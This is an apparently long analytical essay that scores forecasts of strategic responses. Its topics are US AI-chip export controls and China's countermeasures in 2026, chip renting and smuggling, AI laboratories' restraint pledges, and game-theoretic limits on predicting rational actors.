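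Nvidia's inventory is some evidence of what the company expected. Beijing's delay in approving purchases left Nvidia with too many H200s, and it took a $400 million charge in the first half of 2026. Nvidia need not have been confident of the sales, because a company can rationally build stock for a sale it thinks has only a 50% chance. The charge still shows that misjudging when a government will act can be expensive, even if the government later allows some of the sales.

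The evidence so far suggests that China is not growing more dependent on foreign chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Estimates vary a lot, however, and The Straits Times puts Chinese chips at about 41% of the market in 2025, which implies a much larger foreign share than TrendForce's figure. The expected fall doesn't refute Nvidia's argument, because Beijing never allowed the large sales that were supposed to create the dependence.

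The argument failed at an earlier step because it assumed that Beijing would allow what Chinese companies wanted to buy. The companies rented and smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that Nvidia was right about demand. But Chinese dependence on American chips also required Washington to permit sales, Beijing to permit purchases, Chinese companies to buy in large quantities, and those purchases to weaken demand for Chinese chips. Even if each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 41%.

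Forecasters could also have predicted refusal correctly but for the wrong reason. If Beijing was mainly protecting its chip industry, it should allow purchases where Chinese makers can't meet demand. If it was mainly worried about security, it should keep American chips out of sensitive systems even during a shortage. The capped purchases fit both explanations, so a negotiator can't infer from them which concession would make Beijing buy more.

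### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

The rule of 16 November 2026 covers computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres outside China. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit on rentals is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of chip power. That is about 760 H200s. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than this to a company headquartered in China. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later starts using them for such a customer.

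Analysts thought China could either retaliate at once or wait. Retaliation was plausible because the truce rested on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. It was also easy, because China's suspension of its mineral export controls was about to expire. But Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen, and retaliation might have ended the truce. China also had less reason to retaliate because the rule had exceptions and Chinese companies could still use data centres in the United States.

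Beijing chose to be friendly at the summit. Xi met Trump at the airport on 18 November, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office in 2013, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's account of the next day's talks did not mention AI chips. Xi said disagreements the two sides couldn't resolve immediately "should be managed constructively", NDTV reported.

Shortly after the Commerce Ministry extended the minerals suspension on 24 November, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced that it would buy 50 Boeing jets. The extension lasts only two months, whereas the original suspension lasted a year. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explained to VOA that the new end date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January, though the shorter term could also look like a warning.

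Beijing may have waited partly because it was unclear who was in charge of American policy. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing recognised that different American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. Lutnick, who runs that department, favours selling chips to China, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). A forecaster who treated the American government as one party could easily miss this possible reason for Beijing to wait.

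It remains unclear whether the robot controls of 30 November were a response to the chip rule. By early December, Beijing had not publicly tied any countermeasure to the rule.

The ministry's 17 November threat to respond if the United States "persists" still stands, but the ministry didn't say what would count as persisting. If it meant letting the rule take effect, the United States did that two days later and Beijing didn't carry out its threat. If it meant keeping the rule after the public comment period, the threat can't be tested until that period closes on 19 January 2027.

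### Which forecasts can be judged

Before the rule appeared, two other analysts disagreed about how China would use rare earths. Ahead of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Hu Xinyue of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought China was more likely to bargain with them than to use them for outright coercion. In September, the consultant Paul Triolo said Chinese officials would treat any new American control as a violation of the truce and "retaliate strongly via expanded controls on rare earths".

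Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies wrote in May that the coming summit would most likely produce another extension of the tariff pause. The governments agreed on an extension, but not until September, according to The New Indian Express' *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs*.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
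|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, before the May 2026 summit | Rare earths more likely to be bargaining chips than outright coercion | None | Consistent so far |
| Hsiao, May 2026 | No major deal at the May summit | May summit | Right |
| Hsiao, May 2026 | Relative stability for the rest of 2026 | End of 2026 | Open |
| Su, May 2026 | The May summit extends the tariff pause | May summit | Wrong: extended in September |
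| Triolo, September 2026 | Strong rare-earth retaliation for any new control | None | Has not happened |
| Wong, 17 November 2026 | Targeted measures, with the truce kept | None | Truce kept, measures disputed |

Only two of the six forecasts had deadlines that have passed, and neither was about a chip control. One of them, Hsiao's, was right. She predicted no deal that would change the basic competition between the United States and China, and the American chip controls stayed largely in place. This was easy to get right, because a forecast of no change would have been right too.

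She expected stability for the rest of 2026, partly because Trump had held back new export controls. He stopped holding them back in November, but the truce has survived so far. If it lasts until the end of the year, her forecast will have been right even though one of her reasons for it no longer held.

Triolo's forecast is hard to judge because he gave no deadline. As he expected, Washington introduced a new control and China's Commerce Ministry called it a breach of the leaders' understandings. The rare-earth controls he predicted had not followed by early December, but they could still come in January. An importer who bought six months' supply of rare earths in September because of his forecast would have spent money on a shortage that had not yet arrived, though she would be protected if it came in the new year.

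Hu's forecast has been more accurate so far, but it would be hard to disprove. China agreed to suspend its October 2025 rare-earth controls after three weeks, in exchange for American concessions. Hu could call that bargaining, but an American manufacturer could just as reasonably call it coercion.

The one clear test was whether the minerals ban would return when the suspension expired on 27 November. It didn't, so Wong was right that Beijing would not abandon the truce by that date. Choosing the right set of past cases mattered more than having an opinion about Xi. An analyst who used the 20% base rate for measures directed only at the United States would have had a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.36 if she had used the 60% rate for countermeasures of any kind.

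An analyst who used the Affiliates Rule as her only analogy would have expected prompt retaliation. That rule would have looked like a close match because it too arrived during a tariff truce and shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

### Direction, timing or means

Experts could have been wrong about whether Beijing would resist, when it would act, or what measures it would use. They can fairly be credited with mostly getting the first right. Beijing protested the November rule, left its threat in place and tried to save the truce, much as Wong expected. This was what an American official most needed to know when judging whether the rule would end the truce before the summit.

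A sceptic would answer that this direction was easy to predict. China has objected to American chip controls since 2022, so forecasting another objection takes no expertise. The direction was less certain for the H200, and there the argument for selling assumed Chinese purchases that Beijing at first refused to allow. Triolo and Hu also had conflicting views on rare earths, so an official who consulted both would have learned mainly that experts disagreed.

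Timing is a more common weakness. Su's date for the extension of the truce was four months too early, and Triolo's forecast may also prove early. Most of the other analysts avoided the problem by giving no date. For example, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said on 24 November that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington's next chip move goes further. This describes China's options reasonably well, but an importer can't use it to decide how many months of gallium to store.

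The analysts are not entirely to blame for this. Journalists asked them to explain events and seldom asked for the probability of a ban by a certain day. Governments may not have chosen a date themselves, either. Zhou Mi suggested that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington enforced the rule. If so, Beijing had not yet decided, and analysts could not have learned its decision by knowing more about China.

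Experts had the most trouble predicting which means China would use. On 24 November, Wong listed regulatory reviews and pressure on American companies' access to the Chinese market as options besides minerals. Six days later, the Commerce Ministry announced controls on robots. If the controls were retaliation, Wong correctly expected a limited response, but his examples would not have helped an American company that imports robots prepare for it. If they weren't, China may still retaliate in one of the ways he listed.

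Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* recalls that some analysts had thought letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad would give Washington leverage if the companies came to depend on them. The November rule used that dependence, and Beijing did not retaliate openly in the first weeks. The leverage theory predicts this, but Beijing would also have held back if it wanted to protect the truce, which covers far more trade than rented computing does.

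Any Chinese response in the coming weeks will be harder to attribute to a particular cause. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods, and China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond to those as well. Four days later, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

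If the minerals ban returns on 28 January, analysts could attribute it to the chip rule, the tariffs, the end of the truce or a new round of controls. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting retaliation against the chip rule would have to say beforehand how a judge should decide which of these was the cause. She could avoid the problem by forecasting only whether the ban will return, which is also what a company buying gallium needs to know.

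## How chip sellers, compute buyers and AI developers responded

Companies that evade American rules try to hide it, so their responses are harder to observe than Beijing's countermeasures, which it announces because it wants Washington to notice them. Researchers can still compare some forecasts with what chip sellers, compute buyers and AI developers did.

### Chip sellers

The US chip controls applied to chips above published limits, and Nvidia repeatedly designed chips for China that fell just below them. The October 2022 rule covered chips with high computing power that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A month later Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing power but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. It then reduced the H100's transfer rate to make the H800.

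In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the transfer-rate test and tightened the limits on computing power. For a chip of the size Nvidia was making, the limit was 2,400 units of total processing performance. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had 2,368.

Nobody seems to have published a dated probability for any of these designs before they appeared, so no analyst has a scored forecast to cite. But the H20's speed would have been easy to predict roughly from the limit published in the rule, even without knowing anything about Nvidia's managers. Nvidia had already adapted two chips to the first limit, and its customers would pay more for a faster chip, so designing one well below the new limit would have given up sales for no legal benefit. Forecasters have no comparable published number to help them predict how a government will retaliate.

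The limit was less helpful for predicting the chip's usefulness. The 2023 rule didn't restrict memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the standard H100, which made the chip better at running trained models than its computing power suggested. Legal sales were also large. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, five times the number of Ascend 910B chips Huawei reportedly made.

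Designing a chip to stay within the export limit did not guarantee sales. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, although it was below the limit. The H200, which the Institute for Progress estimated was almost six times as powerful as the H20, was far above the limit, so its sale depended on decisions by Trump and Xi.

Sellers have been more cautious where the rules are vague. The November 2026 rule stopped chip factories from certifying for themselves that a Chinese customer's advanced chip needed no licence. The chipmakers TSMC and Samsung then paused shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk expects most of the phone chips to get approval eventually. Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year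 lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent before the rule appeared, because American officials had expressed concern.

Nvidia also moved early, announcing on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations. Congress was still negotiating a law that would require tracking. A reasonable guess is that sellers do as much as a clear limit allows and leave a wide margin when the limit is unclear. But these are only a few cases, from a month when a smuggling scandal gave every seller extra reason to be careful.

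### Compute buyers

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had three main alternatives: stockpile them before a rule took effect, rent them abroad, or smuggle them. Renting was legal until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May that the US government could have restricted renting through conditions on export licences but had not done so.

Buyers stockpiled when they expected tighter rules. A Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, probably to get ahead of the controls that arrived in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. Companies have time to stock up while a government debates a rule, so forecasts of the rule's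 effect should allow for purchases made before it.

Estimates of renting and smuggling seem to disagree widely.

| Source of estimate | Date it describes | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Late 2026 | Nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027, without the new rule | Nearly a third | 7% |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | More than a third | – |
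| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About a fifth | – |

The institute's two figures for renting, "nearly a quarter" and "nearly a third", appear to measure the same share at different dates. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the underlying amounts in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power). Rented computing power was to grow from 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and China's total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The rented share would therefore rise from about 22% to 32%.

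The smuggling figures are not consistent in this way. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000 H100-equivalents, while 7% of 8.8 million is about 620,000. If smuggling had stopped in 2026 and the smuggled chips already in China had kept working, they would still have made up about 10% of the total at the end of 2027. The 7% may cover only recently smuggled chips, or the institute may have revised its estimate or assumed that many older chips would be retired. The drop from a fifth to 7% is therefore not necessarily a forecast that smuggling would decline.

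ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of China's computing power changed for a different reason. It fell from over a third in April to about a fifth in November because ChinaTalk built a new model of China's computing power, not because Chinese companies rented less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so a third of that was about 930,000. The November model includes roughly 1.2 million in rented clusters large enough to train leading models. These rented amounts are fairly similar, and most of the disagreement is about China's total computing power. Forecasters would therefore do better to predict the number of rented chips than their share.

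Smuggling is harder to measure. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI estimates that it supplied around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. The institute's figure was a fifth. Epoch works from indictments, investigative reporting and gaps in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American non-profit C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, and found $13.4 million worth passing through Southeast Asia and India from 2022 to 2025. A forecast of "less than $100 million" could therefore look accurate by C4ADS's count but far too low by Epoch's estimate.

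The simplest prediction, that some companies would evade the rules, was nearly certain to come true. If 50 intermediaries each have an independent 5% chance of diverting chips, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Governments need to know how much computing power gets through, and the estimates above show that experts can't agree on this even after the fact.

### What the November 2026 rule will do to Chinese developers

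Forecasts of the new rule's effect are still unresolved. ChinaTalk's model estimates how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of computing power than they would have without the rule. For every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops, the model adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

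The rule's effect is very uncertain. It exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what users see. The data-centre company DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, that serve Chinese tenants, and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The exemption gives ByteDance a reason to describe as much of its computing as it can as recommendation. The history of the A800 and H20 chips also suggests that companies will sign contracts just below the rule's size limit, perhaps with one developer renting through several apparently unrelated companies.

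Chinese companies had planned to expand much further. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have provided nearly as much computing power as all the rented clusters in ChinaTalk's model. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted that Chinese technology giants would double their overseas leasing by 2029.

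Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, Hindustan Times reports. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no other large businesses to support them, and Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar called stalling "an existential risk" for them. But Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks middlemen may be able to lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

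In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". If no Chinese model matches Fable by spring, supporters may credit the rule, but Musk's forecast could also have been too optimistic from the start. Existing data centres have ninety days to obtain licences, so the rule will have been fully in effect for only a few weeks by then.

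Nobody can directly check ChinaTalk's estimate of six months, or any other estimate of a policy's effect. Researchers could instead forecast how much computing power will have been installed for Chinese tenants at three Johor sites by the end of 2027, when Epoch could count it. These sites hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The count would miss any capacity that moved to Kazakhstan, so a good forecasting question would also cover new sites.

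### Whether AI developers jointly promised restraint

Forecasters at the 2023 AI Pathways workshop gave a median probability of 50% that three of the largest AI laboratories would "issue a joint statement committing to constrain capabilities development or deployment before 2027". Several events come close to meeting that wording.

| Event | Three of the largest laboratories | Joint statement | Commitment to constrain development or deployment |
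|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Arguably | Only if risks pass a threshold |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | No, individuals signed | Yes | No |
| Support for a slower pace, 12 September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | No, two companies | No | No |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's training delay, 30 November 2026 | No, one company | No | Yes |

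In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter doesn't count as a response by the companies, because it committed none of them to anything, including OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The letter says that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone.

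Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Anthropic also promised to let outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company and check its safety practices, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator can report that a company is training a dangerous model, but the pledge doesn't oblige the company to stop.

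The White House accord is a better candidate because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed it, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could have all three and still train and release models as fast as before, though a lenient judge could say that internal controls constrain deployment. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

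The older Seoul commitments may have a stronger claim. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the British and South Korean governments announced them on the companies' behalf. The signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. On a strict reading, the promise therefore constrains nothing until a company decides that its own model is too dangerous.

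A similar Metaculus question gives some idea of how a judge would rule. Metaculus asked whether, before 2026, three or more leading laboratories would issue a joint statement committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. It resolved the question as no, even though the Seoul commitments had been made more than a year earlier. The workshop's wording is broader because it includes deployment. Even so, "no" looks like the better answer as of early December, because the accord was joint but required no slowdown, and Anthropic acted alone in delaying its training.

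The workshop's 50% forecast will have a squared error of 0.25 whichever way the question resolves. Forecasters did better on Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*. In an early copy of that question, 53 people gave a combined forecast of 17%, for a squared error of 0.03. Their deadline was a year earlier, but this explains only part of the gap. At a constant monthly rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2026 implies a chance of about 40% by the end of 2025. The workshop participants were probably too optimistic about cooperation between companies, and they had been too pessimistic about a government reporting requirement.

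They also misjudged the timing for individual leaders. They gave about a 25% chance each that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025. Both supported a slower pace in September 2026, too late to count. Forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size before 2026. Apparently none did, but less than a year later Anthropic announced a delay that came close to such a pause.

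### Anthropic's changed promise and its delay

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors. The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would move ahead and the world would be no safer.

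The obvious criticism of the new policy is that it lets Anthropic continue when a rival is close behind, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* counts formally weakening a commitment as going back on it, so the February change qualifies, even though Anthropic made it openly and explained why. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Anthropic would never break its policy could still have missed that the policy would change.

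Nine months later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He also proposed legislation. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's new policy probably didn't require a delay under those conditions. An analyst who concluded in February that Anthropic would never slow down unless its rivals did too would have been wrong by November.

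Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described an emerging view in July that no laboratory could slow down alone without losing too much ground to competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to refute this view, and the company continued smaller-scale research during it, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out. But the delay shows that companies have some room to act alone despite competition, perhaps because they also care about security, reputation and future regulation.

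Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the stock-market listing prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

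### Firms compared with governments

Chip sellers are easier to predict than governments when a rule contains a clear number, because they mainly seek profit and can see what the limit is. AI developers' motives are less clear. When they ask for regulation, they may be worried about their own technology, or they may want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, as Trump's adviser David Sacks charged after Amodei's second essay. Anthropic would be expected to support mandatory audits with either motive. Its response to a rule that cost large companies more than small ones would be more informative, because it would be more likely to accept such a rule if it were worried about the technology.

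Public companies also have to tell investors about major risks, and their disclosures reveal things that a foreign ministry would keep secret, such as Anthropic's delay or the share of DayOne's revenue that comes from one customer. The disclosures are less useful for detecting evasion. American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but it may take years to establish where all the chips went. A forecasting question about how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2026 should therefore specify which estimate will settle it, and the date of that estimate, because an indictment in 2028 could change the answer.

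## When a forecast of a strategic response is informative

Experts did little better than guessing when they forecast the outcomes of Green and Armstrong's disguised conflicts, while 94% of forecasts by Canada's intelligence analysts were on the right side of 50%. Part of the difference probably comes from what each group had to forecast. The table compares five of the cases on seven conditions that could make a response easier or harder to predict.

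| | Disguised conflicts | US tournament | Canadian analysts | 2023 workshop | Chinese countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | To the end of the dispute | About three months | Up to about a year | Two to seven years | Days to months |
| Options | Three to six | Usually two | Two | Mostly two | No fixed list |
| Similar past cases | Not supplied | Often available | Varied | Almost none | Five |
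| Feedback to forecasters | None | Scores as questions closed | Managers' review | None for years | Late and ambiguous |
| Visibility of the outcome | Clear | Clear | Mostly clear | Public but disputed | Public, with disputed causes |
| Hidden intentions | Central | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Central |
| Precision of the question | Fixed list | Written criteria | About 80% could be scored | Loose | Few deadlines |

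The tournament forecasters had a short horizon, precise questions and regular feedback all at once, so their record can't show which of these helped most. With more conditions than cases, several different explanations would fit the table equally well. Other evidence addresses the conditions one at a time, but it is uneven.

| Condition | Kind of support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Many scored forecasts, no experiment | Error grew with the number of years ahead |
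| Number of options | Experiment | Splitting a question into scenarios inflated experts' probabilities |
| Similar past cases | Experiments, with mixed results | Real analogies helped, imagined frequencies didn't |
| Feedback | Inferred | Conflict experts seldom get it, and the tournament didn't test it separately |
| Visibility | Inferred from a few cases | Estimates of chip smuggling disagree widely |
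| Hidden intentions | Theory and a few cases | Beijing's threats and delays |
| Precision | Inferred from a few cases | The workshop's score depended on how a judge read two questions |

How far ahead a forecast looks is a poor guide to its accuracy unless the topic is also taken into account. In the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues, error grew about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year for forecasts of border changes as for forecasts of nuclear proliferation. They judge whether a question is precise enough with what they call the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Brian Wong's forecast of "targeted measures" fails this test because that person would have to ask which measures count as targeted.

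Feedback is plausibly important, though nobody has isolated its effect on forecasts of responses. Green and Armstrong note that an adversary may leak misleading information, and that an expert who misunderstood a conflict may also misread accurate news about how it ended.

### A threshold model of retaliation

A simple model helps explain why some responses are much easier to predict than others. Suppose that a state retaliates if its net benefit from doing so is above zero. An expert estimates this benefit as m, and her errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. If she has no other reason to expect retaliation or restraint, then

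P(retaliation) = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. An estimate half a standard deviation above zero gives a 69% chance of retaliation. An estimate two standard deviations above zero gives 98%.

When a state or firm has much more to gain from one option than from the others, an expert can badly misjudge how much more and still predict its decision. Nvidia stood to gain so much from selling a chip just below the export limit that an analyst could have misjudged the gain by billions of dollars and still expected Nvidia to sell one. Beijing's decision on the minerals ban in November 2026 was probably closer, since retaliating would have shown resolve but endangered the truce. A small error about how much Xi valued showing resolve or preserving the truce could have reversed the forecast.

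Better information helps most when the decision is close. If the expert halves her error, the 69% rises to 84%, while the 98% can rise only slightly. But some of her remaining error may come from things that only the leader knows, or that he hasn't decided yet.

The expert should also take the base rate into account. If retaliation is rare, an expert who considers each case on its own will predict it too often. Suppose that only 20% of comparable measures led to retaliation, and that net benefits vary between cases as much as her estimates err. The 69% then falls to about 40%, and the 98% to about 79%.

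The model also shows why the percentage of forecasts that are correct depends so much on who chose the questions. The expert predicts the right decision 75% of the time if net benefits are as likely to be positive as negative and vary as much as the errors in her estimates. She is right 85% of the time if net benefits vary twice as much as her errors, and 65% of the time if they vary half as much. The organisers of the US tournament looked for questions that could sensibly be given a probability between 10% and 90%. In this model, that range excludes every case in which the estimate is more than about 1.3 standard deviations from zero.

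### Why negotiation can leave only the close decisions

Governments also choose their moves with the rival's response in mind, which may remove the cases that are easiest to forecast. Gartzke (1999) makes this argument about war in *War Is in the Error Term*. He imagines a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round. The players would soon learn who wins and stop betting. Similarly, two states can settle a dispute according to the strengths and weaknesses they can both see. They fight because of what they can't see, such as how much loss the other is willing to bear, and each has a reason to bluff about it. Gartzke concludes that researchers may learn to predict crises, but may do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

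His numerical example seemed to give a 50% chance of war, but Coletta and Gartzke (2003) corrected it in *Testing War in the Error Term*. In the example, two states are equally likely to win a war over a prize worth 100. The war would cost state A 20 and state B anything from 0 to 50, and only B knows its own cost. A demands a share of the prize, and B fights if the demand exceeds 50 plus B's cost. A's best demand is 65, at which B fights 30% of the time. If war would cost A 40, its best demand is 55, and the chance of war is 10%.

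A forecaster who knew everything except B's cost would say 30% in every such dispute. She would be perfectly calibrated, but she couldn't tell the disputes that end in war from the others. Her forecast would still help A, because it shows how the risk of war rises with the demand.

Chip controls may work similarly. If American officials chose the exceptions in the November 2026 rule to keep Beijing just short of retaliating, Beijing's decision was close and therefore hard to predict. But this assumes that officials anticipate their rival well. A divided or careless government will sometimes adopt a rule even when an outside expert could easily predict that it will provoke a response.

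### When the outcome depends on what each side expects

In an AI agreement, unlike in the threshold model, the benefit of acting depends on what the other side is about to do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause advanced AI development. Each then chooses whether to pause or secretly continue. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both continue. If only one continues and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the country that paused gets 0.6. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Gan chose these values for illustration.

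Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a secret programme in time. If a country expects the other to pause, pausing is worth 2.5 and cheating is worth 2.1, the average of 1.0 and 3.2. If it expects the other to cheat, cheating is worth 1.0 and pausing only 0.8. Each country does best by copying what it expects the other to do, and it should pause if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to pause.

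Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore stable. To predict which would happen, an expert who knew every payoff exactly would still need to know what each government believes about the other. A summit or a leaked memo can change those beliefs overnight without changing the payoffs.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) gives a reason to think that this problem is less serious than it looks. In the games it studies, each player has slightly different, imperfect information about the situation, which often leaves only one stable outcome. In simple cases where these differences are very small, each player acts as if the other were equally likely to choose either option. A government that gave its rival a 50% chance of pausing would pause in the example, because it needs only a one-in-three chance. If inspectors found only 40% of secret programmes in time, it would need somewhat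 better than even odds and would not pause. So the outcome would be predictable in principle, but only to someone who knew quite precisely how good the inspections were.

Prediction is harder still when the parties want opposite things. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a game in which two players choose heads or tails each day. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Neither knows how much the other values the prizes. If the player who wants to match expects tails and plays tails, an opponent who predicts this will play heads, and the first player's prediction will be wrong.

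Both players could predict well only if at least one of them chose at random. A rational player does this only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, which has essentially no chance of happening. So at least one player keeps predicting badly. According to a manuscript of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, this happens in almost every round, but according to the published abstract, it happens only "a positive fraction of the time".

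Customs officers and chip smugglers are in much the same position. If the officers expect chips to pass through Malaysia and search there, the smugglers have a reason to use another route. But Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still see regular patterns in the players' average behaviour. An analyst might therefore forecast how many chips will get through in a year, even if nobody can forecast the next route. When Washington and Beijing decide whether to keep a truce, they are less like the two players, because both gain from keeping it.

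### Forecasts that change the response

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication.

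Suppose an adviser publishes a probability p that China will retaliate against a draft chip rule. Officials soften the draft more when p is higher, so the true probability of retaliation becomes 60% minus half of p. If she publishes 60%, which would be correct if officials ignored it, the true probability falls to 30%. If she publishes 40%, the true probability becomes 40%, so her forecast is correct.

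If officials instead soften the rule only when the forecast reaches 50%, and softening it cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, no single forecast can be correct. The adviser then has to give a separate probability for each draft of the rule, which is the remedy Boeken and colleagues describe.

A forecast that comes true may also give officials very little information. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that calibrated forecasts always exist when forecasts influence outcomes, but that they may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. If officials adjusted every draft until the risk of retaliation was 40%, an adviser could say 40% each time and be perfectly calibrated without identifying which drafts would lead to retaliation.

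Some forecasts make themselves more likely to come true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for this:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability

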